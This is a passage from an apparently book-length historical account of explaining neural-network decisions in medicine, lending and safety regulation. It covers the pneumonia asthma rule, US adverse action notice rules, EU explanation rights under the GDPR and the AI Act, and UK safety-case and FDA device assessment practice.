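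PAPNET, a commercial system for screening cervical smears, was the main exception to neural networks' lack of clinical use. A technician screening a smear has to search thousands of cells for the few that suggest early cancer. PAPNET's networks scanned the slide and showed a pathologist pictures of the most abnormal areas. Several studies found it at least as good as human screeners, although none measured its effect on patients' health. PAPNET gave no reasons for its choices, but the pathologist hardly needed any because the pictures showed the cells themselves. The system failed for commercial reasons, not because it was a black box. According to Gant, Rodway and Wyatt, the manufacturer charged a high fee for each test, angered American pathologists with marketing that allegedly implied they might miss cancers, and went into liquidation.

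### Who would be liable

Under English law, a doctor who misreads a scan is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the same reading. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt applied this test to lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. These scans are often ambiguous, so radiologists may reasonably differ about them, and both a missed embolism and unnecessary treatment can be fatal. But developers train each network for one task, so there is no body of similar networks to compare it with, and they expected the courts not to allow a network the same leeway as a doctor.

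An injured patient might instead sue the manufacturer for selling a faulty product, without having to prove negligence. This would probably work if the network was part of a machine, but perhaps not if the law treated it as software. The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. This defence would be stronger for a black box, since nobody can see how the network reaches its results. The hospital would then have to show that relying on the network had been reasonable, so opacity could shift the risk of liability from the manufacturer to the hospital.

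Gant, Rodway and Wyatt recommended that a radiologist look at each scan in light of the network's answer and make the final decision. If nobody could check a network's results against known facts, they would allow its use only with the patient's informed consent. They also wanted official bodies to supervise networks, much as existing bodies supervise pathologists.

Liability also depended on what a hospital did with a prediction. To learn what makes critical illness fatal, Dybowski, Gant and colleagues had built a network that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Another group's system made similar predictions and drew heavy criticism from people who saw it as a way to ration treatment. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt thought a hospital that withheld care because of such a prediction would have no defence, even if the patient died as predicted, because a doctor's duty is to the individual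 patient. On that view, even a perfect explanation of the prediction would not have helped the hospital.

### The asthma rule

The best-known medical argument against black boxes comes from an attempt in the 1990s to treat more pneumonia patients at home, which is cheaper and often more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods of identifying patients who were unlikely to die. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

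Each model selected a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those patients had died. When the share was about 30%, the death rate among the selected patients was below 1.5% for every model. For shares between 10% and 60%, the death rates for all the models were within one percentage point of each other. The network was among the best, along with logistic regression and a method that combined several regressions in a tree. But Cooper and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 27,000 patients, and for some comparisons over two million, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model. These results do not support accounts in which the network clearly predicted deaths best.

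One of the other methods learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) adapted it to the problem in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. When they treated all errors as equally bad, the rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but they labeled nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. Rules that achieved this put 1,521 patients in the group, of whom 15 died. Their overall accuracy was 44.6%, because they classified so many survivors as high-risk. A typical rule was that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk.

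*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner in the 1997 study, which Rich Caruana had worked on, also found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

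Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. A model trained on hospital records learns the 5% rate, which is well below the 11% average, and so recommends treating these patients at home, where 20% of them would die.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same kind of data and was more accurate than the rules. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining it. But Caruana and colleagues write that the researchers worried about similar patterns they had not noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the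 asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

No test on the hospital records could have revealed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption behind such a test, which is that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption is false for asthma. They could not check it by sending patients home at random because they considered that unethical.

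### How much the story proves

The account is credible because Caruana was there, but he and his colleagues published it about twenty years later. Neither the 1997 paper nor the one by Ambrosino and colleagues mentions an asthma rule or a decision to reject the network. The 1997 paper does say that trained networks are difficult to inspect or add medical knowledge to, so the general concern already existed at the time.

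The figures that Caruana and colleagues give for the network's advantage also need care, because they come from a different set of patients than the 14,199 described above. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. This score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

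The larger lead probably comes from Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where a special kind of network did better than ten other models on data from 2,287 patients. The researchers, again including Caruana, then estimated how using it would affect the cost and quality of care, so they had not given up on networks altogether. The new data were also safer to learn from, because they included patients treated at home and counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as a bad outcome even if the patient survived. Successful intensive care was therefore less likely to make a dangerous illness look harmless.

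The strongest support for the researchers' caution came later, when Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients using a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Anyone can look at the curves, and the model scored slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. If so, correcting the network for asthma alone would have left other patients in danger.

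The story doesn't prove that the network was unusable. Once the researchers suspected a problem with asthma, they could have compared the network's output for each patient with and without asthma. To look for problems nobody suspected, they could have done the same for all the inputs or extracted a decision tree with Trepan, then a new method. These checks might have missed a pattern that depended on a combination of inputs or affected few patients, but they could have shown the researchers a good deal more about the network than its test score did.

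### Acceptance and understanding

Experts noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) discussed the many techniques, including neural networks, proposed for making sense of large databases. In 2001 the same researchers published an experiment on whether medical experts would accept machine-learned rules. They compared ordinary learned rules with rules learned under monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction in which an input may change the prediction. For pneumonia, such a constraint could prevent asthma from lowering the predicted risk.

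The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and on average the experts were more willing to use them. Developers could apparently make rules more acceptable without losing accuracy. The result also suggests that some of the odd conditions in learned rules are accidents of the data, perhaps including the Benelux lender's rule about income.

However, being willing to use a rule is different from understanding it. A doctor who rejects the asthma rule has understood it, while another may accept a model because its first few rules are familiar, for example that older patients are at greater risk, without knowing what the rest of it does. The experiment shows that experts prefer rules that agree with what they already know, and this preference will mislead them whenever that knowledge is wrong. A constraint that removes a dangerous rule about asthma could also remove a discovery.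 Researchers who want to learn something new from a network should therefore examine surprising rules closely before deleting them.

The experts' stated willingness also has the same weakness as the 1981 survey of physicians, because people may not do what they say they would. A better test of understanding would ask doctors to predict the model's answer for a new patient, or to find an error planted in the model. The later study of decision tables used roughly this kind of task, but its participants were not doctors.

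### Relying on what nobody can explain

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, which is a good argument that they can sometimes rely on a black box. But doctors now expect a new drug to go through trials on patients, and around 2000 networks had been through almost none. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt also contrast a network with a thermometer, which people can trust because they know how it works. Networks lacked both a known mechanism and a record of helping patients, either of which would have made them easier to trust.

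A trial can reveal harm that nobody expected, but a trial of the pneumonia network might have shown the danger to patients with asthma only after some of them had died at home. A doctor who read the asthma rule could have objected before then.

An explanation may even make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose a 25-year-old woman with asthma has pneumonia, and a network trained on the hospital records puts her at low risk. The program lists her age, normal blood pressure and normal temperature as the three inputs that most lowered the network's estimate. Asthma lowered it too, but it ranks fourth and isn't listed. The three reasons are true of her, they did lower the estimate, and any doctor would find them sensible. A doctor who saw only "low risk" might have remembered her asthma and kept her in hospital, but one who reads these reasons may feel reassured and send her home.

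## Reasons owed by law to the person refused

Doctors could only ask for a network's reasons, but American borrowers have had a legal right to a lender's reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 1995 the European Union adopted a right to know the logic behind certain automated decisions. Neither law mentions neural networks, but both applied to any lender that used one.

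### What an American lender must disclose

Regulation B sets out the Act's details. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice, which either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them within 60 days. Lenders must also send a notice if they close an account, refuse to raise a credit limit or worsen the terms of an existing account. Very small lenders may give the notice orally, and large businesses that are refused credit get written reasons only if they ask.

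The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, presents the text and its official commentary together in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The reasons a lender gives "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't tell applicants only that they failed its internal standards or scored too low. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

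The lender may name only factors that it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the problem was that she had moved too recently. The lender must also name a principal factor such as "age of automobile" even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The law therefore requires the lender to describe its decision but not to justify it. Capon's complaint that scorecards used characteristics which merely correlated with repayment would not help the applicant challenge a refusal or stop the lender from using those characteristics.

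The invented lender's first applicant has low savings, wants a long loan and owns property. Her refusal notice would list two reasons, "savings" and "length of loan". She would not learn that the lender refuses anyone with two of the three adverse facts, or that she would have got the loan if only her savings had been higher.

When a lender combines a score with a person's judgment, as many do, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the network passes her but a loan officer refuses her, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after reviewing her file, the notice must draw on both the score and the review. A lender therefore can't always avoid explaining its network by having an officer make the final decision.

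A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Disclosing these does not satisfy Regulation B, because the factors that lowered the score may not be the lender's reasons for refusing credit.

### How a lender may choose the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, both suited to a scorecard. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the reasons are the factors with the largest shortfalls.

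Suppose the lender replaces its network with a scorecard that has a pass mark of 75. Healthy savings earn 40 points and low savings 10, a short loan earns 35 and a long one 15, and owning property earns 30 and not owning it 20. The first applicant gets 55 points and is 20 short. With invented averages, the comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
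|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Length of loan | 15 | 25 | 10 | 31 | 16 |
| Property | 30 | 25 | −5 | 24 | −6 |

One method ranks savings first, and the other ranks the length of the loan first. The difference hardly matters here because the notice would list both. On a scorecard as large as Hoadley's, which has 27 characteristics, the two methods could easily produce different sets of four reasons.

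Neither method works directly on a network, because a network doesn't assign points to each factor. But lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar", and attribution is an obvious candidate. On a scorecard, an input's Shapley value measured against the average applicant is its points minus the average points for that factor, which is what the second method calculates. The same formula works on a network, but the lender can't show that the results are "substantially similar" because a network has no point shortfalls to compare them with.

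### The ban on using race or sex

The Act separately forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. The invented network uses only savings, loan length and property, none of which is on this list, but the lender still owes every refused applicant its reasons. A lender that refused women because of their sex would break the law even if it truthfully gave that as the reason.

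Technical authors sometimes confused the duty to explain a refusal with the ban on considering certain characteristics. In their 2003 study of credit data, Baesens and colleagues wrote that lenders often had a legal obligation to justify a refusal, which was roughly right for the United States. But they supported this with the list of forbidden characteristics, which would not oblige a lender to explain anything. The list also has at least one exception, since the commentary notes that some credit scoring systems may consider age.

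The confusion is understandable because Congress connected the two duties. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) cites court decisions and a Senate report on the purpose of the notices. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can correct a mistake or improve their credit. But a notice by itself is weak evidence of discrimination. A woman refused for "length of residence" can't tell from the notice whether the lender treats men with the same record more favorably.

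### Did the law keep networks out of lending?

Under Regulation B, an American lender needs a few accurate reasons for each refusal, which it can find without a readable model of the whole network. The regulation has never required lenders to turn a network into rules before using it, though readers of the rule-extraction literature could easily conclude that American law did.

Methods for finding such reasons existed well before 2003. In 1991, Klimasauskas worked out reasons for a refused loan that were nearly an adverse action notice, and Levey's 1995 patent also ranked the reasons for individual loan decisions. These works show that lenders could have produced reasons from a network, but not that any lender sent customers notices written this way. HNC's own fraud system showed its reason codes to analysts, who could check them in a way that a refused borrower can't.

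Some reason codes would also have been unlawful in such a notice. A lender must name the factors that actually affected the score, but Titan's method can select an input that had no effect on it, such as the telephone in the earlier example.

Hoadley's remark that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a model suggests a milder version of the claim. A lender's lawyers may well have preferred a scorecard, whose reasons anyone could check by subtraction. Since scorecards often predicted about as well as networks, the lender had little reason to object. So although the law did not forbid networks, it probably discouraged lenders from using them.

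### American guidance up to late 2026

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders still owe specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that can't identify the reasons can't lawfully use the model. It also may not tick the closest reason on a standard form if that was not the factor it used.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency did not question what any of the documents said, but explained that its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy notes in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.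 The Act and the regulation stayed in force, so lenders that use complex models have the same duty as before, but the agency's explicit statement that complexity does not excuse them from it is no longer in effect.

A larger change in 2026 affected only the ban on discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, effective July 21, that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it put a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate business justification. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which opposes the rule, lists the adverse action notices among the provisions the rule left unchanged.

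This makes the notices more important for networks. Suppose a network learns to refuse people with a certain employment history that is much more common in one ethnic group, though nobody at the lender intended this. Under the new rule, such a neutral criterion breaks Regulation B only if someone intentionally designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or harm a group. But the lender still has to name employment history in its notices if it was a principal reason. Applicants may also have claims under state laws or, for home loans, the Fair Housing Act.

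Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on October 29. The second suit challenges the rule's changes on discrimination, and the duty to give reasons is not in dispute.

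Regulators are still interested in such proxies. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November about rent and employment records in lending decisions. It also reports that another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

Colorado is going further than the federal rule in one respect. From January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to those two areas. The state and federal duties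 complement each other. A complete list of data is better than four reasons for catching a mistyped income, but it doesn't show which entries mattered, and for a model like COMPAS, which uses over 130 facts, the applicant would have a lot to read.

### Europe's right to the "logic involved"

European law started from the worry that computers were replacing people in important decisions. A French law of 1978 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC) extended a version of this right to all member states. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by computer alone, and mentioned creditworthiness as an example. Article 12(a) gave them a right to "knowledge of the logic involved", at least for those decisions.

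Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, a legal analysis of Article 15, identifies four conditions, all of which had to hold before anyone could use the right:

1. Somebody, or a program, makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision has legal effects for that person or affects him or her significantly.
3. It rests solely on automated processing of data.
4. The purpose of the processing is to evaluate certain personal aspects, such as reliability or creditworthiness.

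The third condition is the easiest for a lender to avoid. Bygrave argued that "solely" could not mean that no human had been involved, since people write the programs. A decision is still automated if a loan officer signs whatever the network recommends without actively assessing it. But if the officer really considers each application, the right no longer applies, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the network.

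The fourth condition excluded simpler systems, such as a cash machine that refuses a customer with an empty account. The machine isn't evaluating the customer's character, whereas a program that refuses a loan after analysing a payment history is. The invented lender's use of three facts falls between these two cases. Bygrave discussed a similar case, a pension decision based only on income and assets, and thought there were solid grounds for including it but that the answer wasn't obvious.

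The directive allowed automated decisions in the course of entering into a contract, such as a loan, even when all four conditions held. A lender could refuse applicants this way if it took "suitable measures" to protect their interests, such as letting them put their point of view. Bygrave presumed that the lender had to hear applicants and consider what they said before making a final decision. An applicant who successfully objected could make the lender critically review the criteria behind its decision, but could not make it change them.

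Article 12(a) was potentially more demanding for users of neural networks. Bygrave reasoned that a lender could not communicate the logic of its decisions unless it understood that logic and kept a record of it. The record had to list at least the categories of data and the role each played. A printout of the weights would surely not have been enough. A table of Garson's shares might have met the minimum, although it would have been the same for every applicant and could have ranked the inputs wrongly. The directive also protected trade secrets, but a company could not use them to refuse all information.

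Bygrave compared the right in Article 15 to a house of cards, because it collapsed if a single condition failed, and complained that there was little authoritative guidance on what the conditions meant. The fully automated decisions it covered also did not seem widespread in 2000. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, later looked for case law on the article and found none. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit-scoring company SCHUFA had to disclose the data it had used about an applicant but could keep its formula and weightings secret.

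### The GDPR and the 2025 judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. The rule on automated decisions moved from Article 15 of the directive to Article 22 of the GDPR. The right to know the logic moved from Article 12 to Article 15 and became a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled a refused applicant to an explanation of her own case or only to a general description of the system.

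The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened the right in two cases about credit scores. Often one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the other company draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the scoring company would not have made a decision, even though it might be the only one that knew the logic.

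The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. On February 27, 2025, the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the dispute, which then decides how much she may see.

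The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is closer to Klimasauskas's table of changed applications than to a full set of rules or a list of attributions. The lender could tell its first applicant that it would have accepted her with healthy savings, or with a loan of 12 months or less, which is the information the American notice omits. For the applicant with all three adverse facts, no single change would alter the decision, so the lender would have to describe combinations of changes. With 33 facts instead of three, somebody would also have to choose which of the many possible changes to mention.

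### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates another right to an explanation. It covers most of the AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on one of these systems significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

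Unlike the 1995 directive and Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be *solely* automated. A lender whose officers make the final decision with a network's help would therefore have to explain the network's role. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most in these mixed cases.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, so people would have had a legal right to demand explanations more than a year before developers had to make these systems transparent enough for their users to interpret.

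### How accurate must a reason be?

Both legal traditions require an explanation to be true of the decision, which in Zhou's terms is a requirement of fidelity rather than accuracy. American lenders must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the European Court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

But neither law sets a measure of fidelity or a minimum score. The closest American regulators came was a note at the end of the 2022 circular. The CFPB accepted that some lenders explained models after the fact with methods that only approximate them, but it required lenders to be able to validate the approximation and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not specify how to validate an approximation or how close it had to be, and the agency later withdrew the circular.

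The researchers' usual measure would not have filled the gap, because it compares an explanation's answers with the network's, and a notice that reads "savings, length of loan" gives no answer. A regulator could instead require lenders to improve the named factors in a refused application and run it through the network again. If the lender told the first applicant that the reason was property, this test would expose the error at once, because she already owns some. The test would be less decisive for an applicant whom the network refused for several overlapping reasons.

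Without such a standard, a lender has considerable freedom in choosing which reasons to give, since their ranking can depend on the attribution method and even on how an analyst groups the data. If grouping moves age from first to fifth, as it did for Hwang and colleagues, a notice with four reasons no longer mentions age. The applicant would have no way of knowing that the grouping had removed it, and the lender might not have noticed either.

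## What safety and medical-device regulators asked for beyond test results

Unlike a refused borrower, who asks for reasons after the lender has decided, a safety assessor has to judge a system before anyone uses it and consider every situation that might arise in use. In Britain, people who assessed safety-critical software wanted a reasoned argument as well as test results. The US medical-device regulator mostly wanted clinical evidence, but it also cared whether a competent person could intervene between the computer and the patient.

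### The safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) takes its definition from Defence Standard 00-55, the UK Ministry of Defence's 1996 standard for safety-related software in defence equipment. The standard calls for a "well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software meets its safety requirements.

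The work begins with hazards, situations that could harm people, society or the environment. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting accidents would be, and turn the results into requirements. In one technique, Function Failure Analysis, they consider what would happen if each of the system's functions failed or gave a wrong output.

Suppose a program controls the cooling valve on a chemical tank, and the main hazard is the valve staying shut while the tank overheats. Engineers can test the program at many temperatures, but they can also read its code. If the code contains an instruction to open the valve above 90°C, and nothing else overrides it, they know the program will signal the valve to open at every temperature above 90°C, including those nobody tested.

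The standard recognises arguments from both testing and analysis, and Kurd and Kelly hold that highly critical uses need both. Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the test cases have to resemble those in real use. Analysis can sometimes establish this without any tests. But a network trained to control the valve contains no instruction about 90°C, so its developer can offer little except test results.

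In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published Paulo Lisboa's review of the industrial use of safety-related neural networks. Kurd and Kelly, who call the review extensive, list medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas of use. They add that networks in these areas had been limited to advising people because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them more control.

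Whittaker (2025), in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, reports that a survey for HSE found over 250 current and potential uses of AI that might affect health and safety, some in the control of equipment and process plant. Cedrec's *HSE's regulatory approach to AI* lists "appropriate transparency and explainability" among the principles HSE now applies.

### Assessing how a network was made

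*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, presented at a computer safety conference in 1997, set out guidelines from Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety and quality of engineering. Nabney, Paven and colleagues thought that assessors could do a good deal without reading a network's weights. They concluded that any assessment had to be statistical, because weights are much harder to interpret than a program's source code. They saw this as a possible advantage, since safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure.

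The software that trains and runs a network is short and conventional, so assessors can certify it by existing methods. Nabney and colleagues compared this software to a compiler, and the trained weights to the machine code a compiler produces. On this view, the training data are part of the program, so developers have to control them as carefully as any other project document. They also have to record the random numbers used to start training so that someone else can repeat the training.

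Under the guidelines, an assessor checks both that the developers worked in a planned and controlled way and that the finished network passed its tests, since neither check is enough alone. Nabney and colleagues also wanted safety-critical networks to monitor their inputs while in use. A network is much less reliable where it had few training examples, so operators who are warned that an input is unusual know to distrust the output.

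They tried the guidelines on two applications. Questar, a commercial product, analysed recordings of brain activity to help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. Someone working by hand took about an hour to analyse one night's sleep in 30-second steps, while Questar did it in ten seconds and in steps of one second. The assessors praised its testing, which included 7,200 samples, but they found several weaknesses:

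- The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project.
- They had not asked doctors how serious each kind of mistake would be.
- Nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results.
- The network tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and nothing in the product warned the user that the data were unfamiliar.

The other application was an early prototype for managing car engines. Engineers normally measure the best ignition timing and fuel injection under a limited number of conditions, store the values in a table, and interpolate between them. The network was meant to replace the interpolation. The assessors found that the developers had not ranked their objectives, which included performance, economy and emissions, or tested an assumption about random errors in the measurements.

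The assessors needed no explanation of the network's decisions to make these findings, only answers about the data, the specification and the developers' assumptions. A doctor would surely want to know that Questar classifies strange recordings as "awake". But such an assessment does not establish limits on a network's output. In the engine example, linear interpolation always gives a value within the range of the measured values around it, while a network offers no such guarantee, however well its training is documented.

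Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software, which is also usually impractical to prove formally correct. Kurd and Kelly replied that error bars and validation methods of this kind still left the network a black box. They disagreed less than this suggests, because Nabney and colleagues accepted that some of their checks relied on rules of thumb, which they thought undesirable where the highest levels of safety were needed.

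### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Kurd and Kelly, who worked at the University of York, proposed four goals that a safety case for a network should meet:

| Goal | Meaning | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly mapped function | The network computes the intended function, or a defined part of it | Analysis of weights and units, or a design in which they have meanings |
| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | Further learning does not spoil answers that were right before | Limits on what the network may learn |
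| Tolerance of faulty inputs | Inputs outside the specified set do no harm | Detecting and suppressing such inputs |
| No hazardous outputs | The output is safe whatever the input | Monitors or bounds on the output |

They thought some applications might not need the third goal. A developer could meet the second by stopping the network from learning once it was installed. This would also keep the safety case valid, but would give up the ability to adapt that had attracted some users.

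To meet the fourth goal with a monitor, without understanding the network, engineers would have to specify much of the function themselves. A monitor could keep the cooling valve at least 10% open, for instance, but 10% may be far too little when the tank is at 95°C. The safe limit would have to depend on the temperature, and perhaps on the pressure and the contents of the tank, so engineers would have to write a limit for every condition.

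Most of the difficulty lies in the first goal. Kurd and Kelly suggested supporting it with decompositional methods, which work from the weights and hidden units. They rejected pedagogical methods, which use only inputs and outputs, because these still treat the network as a black box and "will not be enough to provide satisfactory arguments". They gave sensitivity analysis as an example of a pedagogical method, citing Klimasauskas's 1991 article.

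### Would faithful rules be enough?

Kurd and Kelly were right about sensitivity analysis. Klimasauskas's table of changed loan applications shows how the output varies near one application, and an assessor could collect thousands of such tables without learning how the network responds to applications that fall between the ones tested.

Extracted rules are more promising because they specify an output for every possible input. If the rules match the network exactly, and engineers who read them find that they describe the intended function, they meet the first goal. How the match is established matters, but it shouldn't matter whether the rules came from the network's weights or from querying it.

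Although NeuroRule works from a network's weights, the six rules it extracted from the Benelux lender's network matched that network on the whole sample but cannot match it on every possible input. The researchers could have found the error without examining the weights, by comparing the rules with the network's output on all 256 combinations of its eight yes/no inputs.

Kurd and Kelly's distinction between safe and unsafe evidence is therefore not quite right. When a network has only a few yes/no inputs, a computer can check every case without examining the weights, but for measurements such as temperature, only a proof can cover every value, and a proof needs the weights. Kurd and Kelly's conclusion so holds for most industrial networks, although decompositional methods that treat hidden units as simple switches don't provide a proof either.

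Thrun's interval analysis proves its rules, but they didn't cover some of the robot arm's positions. Kurd and Kelly's first goal allows these gaps, since the network may perform only part of the intended function if engineers have dealt with the hazards of that part. A factory could let the network guide the arm only in positions that a proved rule classifies as safe, and stop the arm everywhere else.

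### Competent human intervention

Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) explain in *Genetic database software as medical devices* that medical regulators had traditionally worried most about software inside machines that could injure people. Faulty software had caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine, to give several patients fatal overdoses. A program that only advised a doctor seemed less dangerous, because the doctor could ignore it.

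The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft policy on software in 1987 and restated it in 1989. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, makers did not have to register a program or notify the agency before selling it if the program allowed "competent human intervention", but they did have to notify the agency if it excluded such intervention. The draft never became a lasting policy. Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps* reports that regulators came to see a single policy as impractical because software was growing more complex so quickly.

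The phrase does not specify what a person needs to intervene competently. A doctor using MYCIN could ask for the rule behind a question and object to that rule. A doctor whose pneumonia network returns "low risk" is just as free to overrule the computer, but can only check its answer against the patient's condition.

### What FDA wanted to know about PAPNET

PAPNET, the neural-network system for checking cervical smears, went to the FDA for approval in September 1994. Two months earlier, the agency had issued *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994), which described the evidence it wanted for such products. American laboratories read over 50 million smears a year and found about 2 million abnormal, so a device that missed one more in every hundred abnormal smears would miss 20,000 more a year.

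FDA wanted trials at three to five sites in different regions, only one of them run by the manufacturer. Makers had to measure sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The people reading the slides had to work without knowing the other method's results. FDA's first choice for the standard of truth was the patient's later health, its second was a biopsy, and its third was an examination of the cervix with samples taken from suspicious areas.

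Makers of devices that interpreted images also had to supply a theory of operation, a hazard analysis and software documentation. These requirements resemble parts of a safety case, but a theory of operation describes how a device works in general, and FDA did not ask for the reasons behind individual results. For "black box-type" devices that left little or no room for human intervention, it said extra studies might be needed to show that the software performed reasonably on the full range of expected specimens.

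PAPNET's maker supplied a good deal of test data. The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*, an item in a trade newsletter, says the application included an 18-month trial with 10,003 patients at ten laboratories. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reports that in a test of 1,247 smears, the system caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. That figure doesn't show how many healthy women the system would have sent for further tests, which is why FDA's guidance also asked for specificity.

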